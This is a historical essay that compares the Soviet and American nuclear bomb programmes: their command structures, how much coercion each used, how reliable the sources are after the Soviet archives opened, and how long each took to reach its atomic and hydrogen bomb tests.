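# Soviet and American nuclear weapons programmes compared: coercion, freedom and results

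## The two bomb programmes and what is being compared

The United States and the Soviet Union were the first two countries to build nuclear weapons. The United States exploded an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, and by the end of 1955 both had tested hydrogen bombs. They built similar weapons under very different political systems. The first Soviet bomb, RDS-1, closely followed the American plutonium bomb. The United States had an elected Congress, private companies and independent courts, while the Soviet Union was Stalin's dictatorship, where the head of the political police was in charge of the project. Historians have therefore compared the two programmes to study how threats help or harm a large scientific project.

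### Fission, bomb material and the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb draws its energy from fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus by a neutron, an uncharged particle. In December 1938 the German radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei break into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons strike them. They published the discovery openly, so physicists in every major power could work on it. Each split releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Engineers hold this reaction steady in a reactor, but in a bomb it multiplies until the material blows itself apart. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain the reaction. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, describes an unpublished Soviet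 paper of 1941 that estimated the critical mass for a bomb at 10 kilograms.

Enriched uranium is one of the two bomb materials. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction that a bomb needs. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can. The two forms are chemically identical, so a factory has to separate them by their slight difference in mass, for example by forcing a uranium gas through porous barriers or by bending beams of charged particles with magnets. Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) attributes about 60 per cent of the American project's budget to this separation.

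The other material, plutonium, hardly exists in nature. Inside a reactor, some uranium-238 nuclei absorb a neutron and then turn into plutonium in two steps. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from the spent uranium, though the material they handle is intensely radioactive. Ord estimates that the American uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs.

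A plutonium bomb was harder to design than a uranium bomb, which can work by firing one piece of uranium into another. Plutonium starts to react too early for that method, and the result is a fizzle. The Americans used implosion instead, in which conventional explosives around the plutonium send shock waves inward from all sides and squeeze it until the chain reaction takes hold. Ord doubts that they would have managed this in time without three experts, John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. Soviet designers started from a description that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory, had passed to Moscow.

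A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which needs the heat and pressure of an atomic explosion to start. In the two-stage design, an atomic explosion compresses and ignites a separate fusion stage. The first American test of this design, in 1952, had the force of about ten million tons of TNT (ten megatons). The Soviet Union tested a less powerful layered design in 1953 and a two-stage bomb of 1.6 megatons in 1955. Citing a letter that the project's leaders wrote just before the 1955 test, Holloway concludes that Soviet scientists had reached the two-stage idea themselves. The hydrogen bomb was closer to frontier work, where nobody yet knows the best route, than RDS-1, which was catch-up work that reproduced something others had already shown to be possible.

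### Who commanded whom

President Franklin Roosevelt approved uranium research in 1939 and the full American programme in December 1942. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), an official history, describes how the programme was run under him. A Top Policy Group set broad policy. Its members were the vice president, the secretary of war, the army chief of staff and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the work through its Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name. Leslie Groves, the engineer officer who had built the Pentagon, commanded it from September 1942. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Private firms built and ran the factories under contract. At Oak Ridge, Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic separation plant and Tennessee Eastman operated it.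 DuPont took on plutonium production.

Congress moved the whole complex into civilian hands with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act set up an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians and a joint committee of Congress to oversee nuclear affairs, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a shorter official account by Fehner and Gosling (2012). The commission took over in January 1947, and Oppenheimer chaired its scientific advisers.

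The Soviet effort was small until the summer of 1945. About twenty physicists worked on it during the war, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014). That page says Lavrentii Beria, head of the security apparatus, had political charge of the project from 1943, whereas Holloway says the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had charge until late 1944. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made it a crash programme, with first call on money, materials and people so that it would finish as early as possible. He signed an edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that created a nine-man Special Committee under Beria. Its only scientists were Igor Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. The First Chief Directorate, which reported to the committee, managed the laboratories, mines and factories. Its head was Boris Vannikov, until then the commissar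 of munitions.

Vannikov is only partly comparable to Groves, though some writers liken the two. Groves combined construction, security and some foreign intelligence in one office, while the Soviet edict put Beria personally in charge of all atomic espionage. Kurchatov's job had no American equivalent. He was scientific adviser on everything from uranium enrichment to reactors, whereas the American laboratories had several chiefs. Yulii Khariton led weapon design under Kurchatov.

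| Function | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Political authority | Roosevelt, then Truman | Stalin |
| Governing body | Top Policy Group; Atomic Energy Commission from 1947 | Special Committee under Beria |
| Construction and production | Groves's Manhattan Engineer District and private contractors | First Chief Directorate under Vannikov |
| Weapons laboratory | Los Alamos, New Mexico (Oppenheimer) | Arzamas-16, at Sarov, east of Moscow (Khariton) |
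| Plutonium | Hanford, Washington | Mayak, in the Urals |
| Enriched uranium | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Plants in the Urals |

Both structures kept outsiders away. The edict barred any organization or individual without special permission from interfering in the directorate's work or demanding information about it. Groves had similar protection in practice. Gosling observes that secrecy let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary peacetime politics, as long as the White House backed him. Insulation from politics therefore cannot by itself explain any difference in results.

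### Four tests of coercion

Coercive organization means running research under threat of arrest, prison or death, with no right to refuse the work, leave it or appeal against mistreatment. Under liberal organization, people can do all three, including appeal in court, and can also criticize the programme, even when the work is secret and the state pays for it. We can place a programme between the two by checking which of these freedoms its people had.

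In the Soviet Union, good physicists, at least, could refuse to work on the bomb. Andrei Sakharov, later the country's best-known dissident, turned down the atomic bomb project a couple of times before he joined the work on the hydrogen bomb. Holloway says that people could decline, but that voicing their objections in public would have been dangerous. The camp prisoners who worked on Soviet construction sites had no such choice. In America, Groves had to persuade DuPont, and he appealed to its managers' patriotism. They resisted and told him that they thought the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low, but then accepted. But the American government also removed the families who farmed the Oak Ridge site, and in 1946 the military moved all 162 inhabitants of Bikini atoll to make room for bomb tests.

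The best evidence that people could leave the American programme is its labour turnover. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, but according to Ord some 500,000 worked on it at one time or another, because conditions were bad and workers quit. Groves also expected the scientists to scatter after the war. He commissioned a public account of the project, the Smyth Report, partly to establish which secrets he could still prosecute them for revealing.

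Kapitsa left differently, withdrawing from the Special Committee after writing to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score. In August 1946 he lost the directorship of his institute and was put under house arrest. Nuremberg Media's *Soviet Physicist Pyotr Kapitsa Arrested* (2021) credits Stalin's intercession for the mild punishment. So a famous man could leave, but he lost his laboratory and his liberty, whereas Khariton stayed for forty-six years.

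Neither country allowed its bomb workers to talk freely. The Americans practised compartmentalization, telling each worker only what his or her task required, and many employees first learned from the radio what they had been making. The two countries differed more over dissent expressed in private. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers told the government that they opposed a crash effort on the hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds, and were overruled. Oppenheimer later lost his clearance to see secret information, so candour was risky in America too. Soviet scientists left no comparable record of moral objection in those years, but they did complain, and the police recorded their complaints. The KGB's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (1957) summarizes for the party leadership, in seventeen pages, what the theoretical physicist Lev Landau had been saying against the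 regime since 1947.

A Soviet scientist in trouble needed a patron. When Lev Altshuler, a physicist at Arzamas-16, defended genetics against the official line, a party group came to investigate him. Khariton told Beria that the laboratory needed Altshuler, Beria asked whether it really did, and the matter ended there. This was a favour that Beria could have withheld. Kapitsa wrote Stalin about a hundred letters over his life and got two replies. An American could go to court, and that possibility affected planning even in wartime. Before the first bomb test, in New Mexico, Groves worried about legal liability for radioactive fallout. Army agents mapped where everyone within forty miles lived, and the planners prepared evacuations. According to Fehner and Gosling, the survey still missed several ranch families, who received significant exposures.

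Scores on these tests also vary with rank. Stalin wanted his leading scientists to be comfortable. Kurchatov (1946), in *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, recorded Stalin saying that the state could let several thousand people live "better than very well", with country houses and cars. In the same conversation, somebody voiced doubts about whom the scientists were really working for. The chemist Istvan Hargittai, in *Tale of two laboratories*, calls Khariton's position a "golden cage", which included a private railway car, and notes that the weapons project sheltered Jewish physicists during the persecutions of 1948 to 1953. Holloway agrees that it sheltered them but thinks the protection would have lasted only as long as they were useful.

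Soviet physicists also had some professional autonomy, meaning the freedom to settle technical questions by their own standards. They had less of it on RDS-1, where the programme's leaders assigned problems they had often already seen solved in espionage material, than on the hydrogen bomb, where Sakharov devised his layered design in a group that had not seen the American material. A senior physicist at Arzamas-16 may have spent his working day much as his counterpart at Los Alamos did, but he relied on the goodwill of a few powerful men, while the American could turn to the law or to another employer.

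### Speed, cost, quality and safety

Historians have judged the programmes on four measures, each of which needs care. Speed is the time from the start of work to a successful test, which depends on what counts as the start. Whether a programme seems fast also depends on who is judging. American observers thought the Soviet bomb had come very quickly, but it came later than 1947, the date Kurchatov had first promised.

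Cost can be measured in money, as a share of national output, or in people. Holloway gives an official Soviet figure of over 600,000 people for 1951, almost five times the American peak. But about half of them were mining or prospecting for uranium, much of it in East Germany, and the count comes from a later stage of the programme. Neither side was trying to minimise spending. Stalin told Kurchatov not to look for the cheapest paths, and Groves skipped the pilot plants that any manufacturer would normally build first, which led to breakdowns. High spending may therefore reflect haste rather than the political system.

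Quality covers the power and reliability of the weapons and how much of the design was original. RDS-1 worked at its first test, but because it was a near copy, it is better evidence of Soviet engineering than of Soviet invention. Safety covers the harm to workers, soldiers and people living nearby, including harm that appeared years later. These measures can conflict, since a manager in a hurry can save time by spending more money or by putting other people's health at risk.

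### Two cases and many differences

Even if all four measurements were exact, they would not isolate the effect of coercion, because the two countries differed in many other ways. The Americans went first, without knowing whether a bomb was feasible, whereas the Soviet crash programme began after Hiroshima had shown that it was. The Americans had 1,200 tons of high-grade uranium ore stored on Staten Island in 1942, but in August 1945 the Soviet government still did not know where its uranium would come from. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the European part of the country, while American industry was intact. Many of Europe's best physicists had fled from Hitler to the United States. Any of these differences could plausibly have moved the date of a first test by a year or more, and their effects cannot be separated by comparing only two programmes.

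Comparing more countries helps a little. Ord calls the wartime race "something of a natural experiment", since all five major powers attempted a bomb, though he cautions that enough chance was involved that a second run might turn out differently. Type of government does not neatly explain the results. Nazi Germany failed, but democratic Britain, which had better theory than the Americans in 1941, lacked the resources to go on alone.

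A claim about what coercion did is also a claim about what would have happened without it. The most useful evidence often comes from following a single decision inside each programme to see who delayed it and why. The British MAUD report of July 1941, which concluded that a bomb was feasible, is a good example because it reached both Washington and Moscow. In Washington, Lyman Briggs, the official in charge of uranium research, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. It stayed there until Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British programme, came to find out why nobody had answered. In Moscow, a copy arrived through a spy in October 1941 and lay unused for about a year. The police state's distrust of its own intelligence may have contributed to this delay, since Beria suspected a deception, but so may the German army's advance on Moscow that autumn. The delay in Washington shows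 that the report could also be neglected where there was no police terror.

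## Which sources to trust, and what the archives changed after 1991

Historians need records made at the time by the people involved to trace how a programme reached a decision. Those studying the American programme have had such records since 1962, when Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson published the first volume of an official history based on government archives, but those studying the Soviet programme had almost none until 1991. Much of the Soviet material that has come out since then came from scientists and spies arguing over who deserved credit, or from ministries that chose which papers to release.

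### What outsiders knew before 1991

Holloway described the evidence behind his book *Stalin and the Bomb* in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994). During the Cold War, he writes, Western authors relied mainly on speeches by Soviet leaders, Soviet writing on strategy and American government data about Soviet weapons. These sources could not show how particular people and institutions had shaped a decision. Two books of 1959, by Arnold Kramish and George Modelski, covered the early research but had little on weapons. The most informative Soviet work was a 1967 biography of Kurchatov by his former deputy, Igor Golovin, who had interviewed people close to Kurchatov.

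German specialists who had worked in the Soviet Union began to leave in the mid-1950s, and American intelligence officers also questioned some of those who came west. The Germans had worked mainly on uranium enrichment, so they probably knew little about the bomb itself. American forecasts of the first Soviet test, made in the late 1940s without such witnesses, varied widely, as Holloway notes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996). The United States detected the test with a long-range system that was ready only just in time. Moscow announced nothing until President Truman made the test public three weeks later.

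Even analysts who could read secret files had to guess. William Burr, writing in the same Wilson Center bulletin, describes a classified Pentagon history of the arms race that the secretary of defense requested in 1974. The history could not establish how far Soviet ground forces had grown between 1949 and 1952, or why. Burr warns that such gaps tempted analysts into "mirror imaging", assuming that the other side reasons as their own does.

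According to The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*, the official Soviet account was that the country's scientists had done all the work without help from intelligence. Many of the scientists believed it. Kurchatov could not tell them where his suggestions came from, and some assumed that another secret Soviet group was working on the same problems. Golovin's biography of Kurchatov emphasizes his scientific intuition.

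### Spies and physicists claim the credit

In 1992 Anatolii Iatskov, who had taken part in atomic espionage in New York during the war, gave photocopies of KGB papers to a Moscow institute for the history of science. The institute's journal prepared 14 documents for print. Khariton asked the Ministry of Atomic Power to block publication of two of them, because their design details could help another country build a bomb, and publishing them would therefore breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The editor consulted Holloway, who asked American specialists and replied that the objection might well be right. By then it was too late to remove the two documents, so the ministry had the whole issue withdrawn, though some copies still reached researchers.

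Sergei Leskov, a journalist at *Izvestia*, told the story in *Dividing the glory of the fathers* (1993), using unpublished material from a colonel in Russian intelligence. He implied that Khariton had wanted to protect his own reputation. Holloway thought this unjust. Khariton had already told him in July 1992 that the first Soviet bomb was a copy. Nobody had objected to the other 12 documents, and they were enough to show how much the scientists had learned from espionage. They include Kurchatov's wartime assessments of the stolen material, which are unusually good evidence because he wrote them to guide the work, long before anybody was arguing over credit.

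By then the argument was bitter, and some KGB veterans claimed that Soviet physicists had contributed nothing to either the atomic or the hydrogen bomb. Khariton and Yuri Smirnov, a physicist who had worked on Soviet weapons and now wrote their history, replied in *The Khariton version* (1993) that the veterans were exaggerating. They pointed to the nuclear research that Soviet physicists had done before 1941, according to *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993). The physicists generally argued that only competent scientists could have checked and used the stolen information, and that it had not helped with the hydrogen bomb. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, a successor to the KGB, largely agreed. It acknowledged that Soviet scientists had used KGB material but said that they had done most of the work.

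Both sides in the dispute had something to gain. Holloway adds that many Russians thought it raised the larger question of whether their country could do original science or would always have to borrow from the West. Khariton's claims about the hydrogen bomb brought him credit, so they deserve less trust than his admission that RDS-1 was a copy, which reduced his credit.

### The Sudoplatov affair

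Pavel Sudoplatov, who headed the department that collated atomic intelligence in 1945 and 1946, went much further than the other veterans. In his memoir *Special Tasks* (1994), he claimed that the physicists Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard had knowingly passed secrets to Moscow, and that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had given technical help. If this were true, the Soviet bomb would owe even more to espionage than Khariton admitted, and the American security officers who distrusted Oppenheimer would have been right.

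The evidence for Sudoplatov's charges was poor. According to Physics Today's *Physicists Refute Charges That Icons Helped Soviets Build Nuclear Bomb* (1994), the American journalist Jerrold Schecter and his wife Leona assembled the book from documents and 20 hours of videotaped reminiscences by Sudoplatov, who was in his mid-eighties. Nearly all the documents in its appendices had already appeared in the withdrawn Moscow journal, and none of them mentions any of the four accused physicists. When American television broadcast parts of the interviews, three Los Alamos veterans wrote in to correct the programme's claim that the physicist George Gamow had given up atomic secrets under blackmail. Gamow had never worked on the Manhattan Project. Sudoplatov also had a motive to exaggerate, since he had cited his supposed successes with the accused scientists in a plea to be released from prison.

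The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reported that Russian intelligence called the book a mosaic of truths, half-truths and inventions, and said that Sudoplatov had dealt with atomic matters for only about a year. After reviewing its own secret files and declassified Soviet documents, the FBI announced in 1995 that it had no credible evidence against any of the four. But Physics Today's *Pseudo-History Redux* quotes Les Aspin, a former defense secretary, as pointing out that their absence from the Soviet lists of helpers did not prove their innocence.

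The historian Robert Conquest, who wrote the book's introduction, argued that documents need as much criticism as memoirs. The affair soon provided an example, when it led to the release of Beria's report to Stalin on a visit that Iakov Terletskii, a Soviet physicist and intelligence agent, paid to Bohr in November 1945. Some of Bohr's answers are garbled, perhaps because Terletskii took no notes. Holloway compared the document with the Smyth Report and found that Bohr had not gone beyond what the American government had already published, though a reader who had only Beria's report might think he was revealing secrets.

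The Schecters later obtained an October 1944 letter in which Merkulov, a senior security official, told Beria that Oppenheimer had helped Soviet sources gain access to research. Four writers debated it in *Was Oppenheimer a Soviet Spy?* (Schecter, Schecter and colleagues). Gregg Herken, a historian, traced the claim to a single officer in San Francisco who was in trouble with his superiors and needed a success to report. He added that Moscow would have had the bomb's secrets much sooner if Oppenheimer had been supplying them, and judged the case "not proven". Hayden Peake, a former army intelligence officer, accepted the letter and its implications. Herken's argument is stronger, because even a genuine secret document may contain an agent's boast.

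### How far to trust a memoir

Most Soviet participants wrote or spoke decades after the events. Holloway lists the usual faults of memoirs, such as vague dates, selective memory and exaggeration of the author's own role, and adds two that were worse in the Soviet case. Participants had to satisfy a censor or censored themselves, and because of compartmentalization, very few had seen the whole project.

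Witnesses can remember even a short conversation differently. At Potsdam in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that America had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, remembered Stalin thanking Truman, and Stalin's interpreter remembered only a nod.

Khariton's stories vary too. He told Holloway that he had protected Altshuler from a party group that visited Arzamas-16 and criticized the physicist. *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, a newspaper interview by Higgins, describes what seems to be the same episode, but there a commission had come to arrest a laboratory supervisor. The article also dates the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test to October 1953, two months too late. In both versions of the story, Beria spares the man because he is useful. A careful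 reader can accept that but should treat the degree of danger Altshuler faced as uncertain.

Private letters from the time are safer sources. Kapitsa's letters, published in Moscow in 1989, show that he objected to Beria's management and to copying the American route, which he considered long and expensive. Many people in the West had long believed instead that he had refused to work on nuclear weapons out of principle.

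### The documents released after Holloway's book

Holloway wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* from interviews, two visits to Sarov, the archives that had opened and papers that Russian colleagues obtained for him. He considered waiting for more material but decided to publish in 1994. In *The Project*, a favourable review of the book, Conquest quotes Holloway's description of the analysis as "inevitably incomplete and provisional". After the book came out, President Boris Yeltsin set up a commission to declassify documents.

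In May 1996 more than 300 people met at Dubna, north of Moscow, to discuss the history of the Soviet atomic project, and some participants described their work in public for the first time. The largest release is the document series *Atomnyi proekt SSSR*, which Riabev began publishing in 1998 with the Ministry of Atomic Energy. Its second volume covers 1945 to 1954. According to Military Review, a Russian military website, a part published in 2005 includes a draft history of the project prepared under Beria in 1952 and 1953. If so, Khariton and Smirnov, who were among the best-informed people in Russia, were wrong to say in 1993 that the Soviet Union had kept no historical record of the project.

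The old official view was that Soviet scientists had designed RDS-1 themselves. The 1992 papers include the description from Fuchs that Kurchatov and Khariton started from, and no serious historian now disputes that they followed the American bomb. Copying it still required a good deal of physics. Khariton told Higgins that the scientists had received sketches without all the calculations, and had to redo the sums in case the material was disinformation.

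American intelligence estimated the size of the Soviet workforce fairly well. In 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). The official Soviet figure for 1951 is over 600,000, though the two counts may cover different groups. Russian publications added detail about who these people were. Arkadii Kruglov, who had worked for many years in the Soviet nuclear industry, published figures for individual sites in 1994. Holloway (2004) says in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of Kruglov's book, that many of the construction workers were prisoners. Kruglov also described the harm to health and the environment, but he never questioned the need for haste.

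Soviet books left Beria out. A volume of reminiscences about Kurchatov published in 1988 never mentions him. The 1945 edict put him in charge of the bomb project, and Khariton called him an "excellent organiser". The record of the Central Committee meeting of July 1953, which party leaders called to condemn Beria after his arrest, is better evidence. They had strong reasons to find fault with him, but they made no serious criticism of how he had run the project. They did accuse him of authorizing the coming hydrogen bomb test without the premier's approval.

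*David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a scholarly review, argues that Holloway still gives Beria too little credit and assumes that Stalin made every important decision. The reviewer cites archival documents showing that Beria first drew Stalin's attention to British and American plans in early 1942. This is hard to reconcile with the story that Beria distrusted the MAUD report, although he could have passed on the news while doubting it.

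The hydrogen bomb documents show that Khariton's claim to Higgins that the work was "absolutely" independent was exaggerated, as was the veterans' claim that the physicists contributed nothing. In 1952 two American physicists, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, had disagreed about what the Soviets could have learned from Fuchs. Bethe thought that Fuchs's early information was so wrong that it would have led them to failure, while Teller feared that it had given them a head start. German Goncharov, a physicist at Arzamas-16, settled much of this in 1996 with papers from the Presidential Archive, which holds the records of the top Soviet leadership. His findings, as Holloway summarises them, support Bethe on the main point. Soviet scientists worked on the early American design until 1954 without success, and Sakharov's layered bomb was original. But intelligence about American research had prompted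 the Soviet work, and Fuchs had passed on more than he confessed, including an idea whose importance neither side yet understood.

In a 2018 interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Holloway said that the later documents would change some things in his book but not the fundamental story. He was judging his own work, but these revisions mostly support him. He already knew in 1992 that RDS-1 was a copy, and his book already treated the hydrogen bomb as a Soviet achievement. His account of how Moscow reacted to the American test of 1952 did change. In 1996 he listed that test among the events that had made the Soviet effort more urgent. A newer document, a memorandum to the premier, Georgii Malenkov, shows that Soviet officials did not know how powerful the explosion had been and were not even sure that it was thermonuclear.

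### Gaps in the record

The memoirs that Holloway used in 1994 came from scientists, managers, German specialists and intelligence officers. He lists none by the prisoners who built the plants. Historians who rely on such memoirs will learn a lot about the pride and anxiety of people who succeeded, and much less about the people the project harmed.

Official control also limited what insiders could say. In 1991 a Russian physics journal printed an American article about who had given away the secret of the hydrogen bomb, and its editors hoped that Soviet weapon designers would answer. The reply, Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov's *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996), took five years to appear because the authorities first had to lift some restrictions. The American government also commissioned chapters on Soviet nuclear tests and their effects on health, as the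 Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Paid Russian Scientists to Write Soviet Arms History*.

The American record is fuller partly because complaints produced written records. When the Atomic Energy Commission charged Oppenheimer with being a security risk, the details of his friendships and the four-to-one vote against him became public. Khariton had enemies too, but historians know this from his own story of a banquet in the late 1940s, where a secret police official said he received many letters denouncing Khariton and believed none of them. Counting the known cases of suspicion, injury or protest in each country would therefore make the American programme look worse, relative to the Soviet one, than it was.

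Important Soviet records were still closed when these historians wrote. Burr found in 1994 that a crucial part of the Cold War remained unexplored because scholars could not use the military archives, and in 1996 the Presidential Archive did not admit foreign scholars. The Schecters later complained that the intelligence files on Oppenheimer remained sealed and that key atomic documents from 1944 and 1945 were missing from the published series.

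Russian historians have continued to publish since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Staffing and Recruiting in the USSR Nuclear Project* (Artemov and Vodichev, 2023) reviews a 390-page Russian study from 2022 of how the project found its staff. Such publications don't show what foreigners can see. Even in the 1990s, Holloway needed Russian colleagues to get him some of his documents, and such help is presumably harder to arrange now.

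## Measuring speed from start dates to first tests

Historians know most of the main dates in both programmes to the day, but they can disagree about which country worked faster because they start counting from different events. The table below gives seven milestones. The first official decision is the day each leader authorized work to find out whether a bomb was possible. The crash programme began in the United States when Groves took command, and in the Soviet Union when Stalin set up the Special Committee. A production reactor is large enough to make plutonium for weapons, unlike the small experimental reactors that came first.

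| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official decision | 9 October 1941 | 28 September 1942 | 12 |
| Start of crash programme | 17 September 1942 | 20 August 1945 | 35 |
| First reactor | 2 December 1942 | 25 December 1946 | 49 |
| First production reactor | 26 September 1944 | June 1948 | 44 |
| First atomic test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 49 |
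| First thermonuclear (fusion) test | 9 May 1951 | 12 August 1953 | 27 |
| First two-stage test | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | 37 |

### Choosing the starting line

From the start of their crash programmes, the Americans took 34 months to reach a first test and the Soviets took 48. This is probably the fairest comparison of how the two countries organized the work, because both projects by then had priority for money and people. It is still imperfect, because espionage helped the Soviets and a shortage of uranium slowed them down.

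The Americans took 45 months from the first official decision to the first test, and the Soviets took 83. Holloway notes that Stalin gave the work high priority only after Hiroshima, so for almost three of those seven years a small group did laboratory work while the country fought for its survival. The 83 months therefore reflect the war more than Soviet organization.

The Americans also had a slow start. They took 69 months to reach their first test from October 1939, when Roosevelt first approved uranium research. Ord calculates that they spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the project as in the three years before. Comparing one country's crash programme with the other country's whole effort is therefore misleading. Setting the 48 months of the Soviet crash programme against the full 69 American months makes the Soviets look much faster, while setting the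 34 months of the American crash programme against the full 83 Soviet months makes them look less than half as fast.

The two countries took almost the same time to get from their first reactor to their first test, 31 months in America and 32 in the Soviet Union. The Americans started their first production reactor, at Hanford, 22 months after their first reactor and reached the test 10 months later. For the Soviets, these stages took about 18 and 14 months. They built their production reactor faster but had more trouble running it. It started up in June 1948 and, according to the Nuclear Museum, worked satisfactorily only that autumn. Holloway says in his interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that problems closed the reactor for a year, but it can hardly have been closed that long before the test, which came only 14 months after start-up.

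Most of the 14-month difference between the two crash programmes arose before their first reactors started. The Soviets started their reactor 16 months after Stalin formed the Special Committee, while the Americans started theirs less than three months after Groves took over. The American figure leaves out earlier work, because physicists in Chicago had been preparing the reactor for most of 1942 before Groves arrived. The historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, says that the Americans built the bomb in 3.5 years, which would mean they started around the beginning of 1942. By that count, the Soviets were only about six months slower. Gordin adds that no country has since built a bomb faster than the Americans, although every later one knew that it could be done.

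### Deadlines the Soviet project missed

RDS-1 was late by the Soviet government's own timetable. On 21 June 1946 Stalin signed *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946), which gave Khariton's new design bureau, later Arzamas-16, deadlines for the plutonium bomb, RDS-1, and a uranium bomb of the simpler gun type, which the order called RDS-2. Each had to pass a ground test and then a flight test.

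The government set new dates in February 1948. In its decree, it admitted that the bureau had not finished the main components in time, and blamed the novelty of the work and unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties (Shamberg, *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, 2001). Shamberg, an economist who had spent most of his career in Soviet research institutes, knew several people from the project.

| Test ordered | Deadline | What happened | Delay |
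|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium bomb on the ground | 1 January 1948 | First test on 29 August 1949 | 20 months |
| The same, new date | 1 March 1949 | First test on 29 August 1949 | 6 months |
| Uranium bomb on the ground | 1 June 1948 | No bomb with enriched uranium before autumn 1951 | About 40 months |
| The same, new date | 1 December 1949 | No bomb with enriched uranium before autumn 1951 | About 22 months |
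| Plutonium bomb in flight | 1 March 1948 | First live drop in October 1951 | About 44 months |
| Uranium bomb in flight | 1 January 1949 | First live drop in October 1951 | About 34 months |

The two flight-test delays are based on reading the order as requiring the drop of a live bomb. The delays were shorter if a drop without the nuclear charge was enough. The uranium delays partly reflect a change of plan, since the Soviets never tested the gun-type bomb. The weapon they tested as RDS-2 in September 1951 was an original Soviet design, which Khariton and Smirnov describe as nearly half the weight of RDS-1 and twice as powerful.

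Enriched uranium caused the longest delay. When the first separation plant in the Urals started up in 1948, its machinery kept breaking down. Even after repairs it could enrich uranium only to 75 per cent uranium-235, while the bomb needed 94 per cent. Engineers had to finish the enrichment at a second plant, which used a 6,000-ton electromagnet. Shamberg says the plutonium bomb's designers had solved all its design problems by January 1949, so the last months before the first test probably went on testing components and making enough plutonium.

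A missed deadline is a sign of slow work only if the deadline was realistic. Kurchatov, Khariton and three managers had proposed these dates themselves, and Holloway thinks Kurchatov was too optimistic. The order allowed ten days to write the technical specifications and about eighteen months to reach a test, when the Soviet Union did not yet have even an experimental reactor. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from their first experimental reactor to a bomb. British physicists had made a similar mistake in the MAUD report of 1941. Holloway recalls that they expected the job to take two to three years, but the Americans needed four.

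### Why the first hydrogen tests were not equivalent

In November 1952 the United States exploded its first two-stage device, in a test called Ivy Mike. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes the CIA's historians as writing that the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953 came "a scant nine months" later. The interval is correct, but the Soviet device was not a two-stage bomb.

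Mike yielded ten megatons and proved that the two-stage design worked. It burned liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that has to be kept extremely cold. The apparatus was the size of a two-storey house, and no aircraft could have carried it. The United States was well ahead in design at the end of 1952, but neither country had a hydrogen bomb it could use in a war.

The Soviet device tested on 12 August 1953 used Sakharov's layered design. It yielded about 400 kilotons and was small enough for an aircraft to carry, but as Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Response* explains, the layers could hold only a limited amount of fusion fuel, which limited its yield. Shamberg calls it the world's first hydrogen weapon, which is fair if a weapon means something an aircraft can carry. The Soviets were also the first to use lithium deuteride, a solid that needs no cooling, as the main fuel. But the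 device gave them no advantage in explosive power, because the Americans had dropped a pure fission bomb of about 500 kilotons from an aircraft two weeks after Mike.

Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954, combined the two-stage design with solid fuel and yielded about 15 megatons. The United States now led in both design and usable weapons, and its air force received a few emergency hydrogen bombs that year. The Soviets dropped a two-stage bomb of 1.6 megatons from an aircraft on 22 November 1955. The Americans did not drop a two-stage bomb from an aircraft until 21 May 1956.

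Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction*, claims that Soviet scientists had caught up with the Americans by 1955 and were ahead in some aspects of engineering. He was judging his own laboratory's work, but the dates of the air drops support him on that point. The Soviet Union still had far fewer weapons. Shamberg estimates that it had about 100 nuclear charges in 1953, when the United States had 1,169. The Soviet lag between the two-stage tests of 1952 and 1955 was 37 months, shorter than the 49 months for the atomic bomb but four times as long as the CIA historians' figure.

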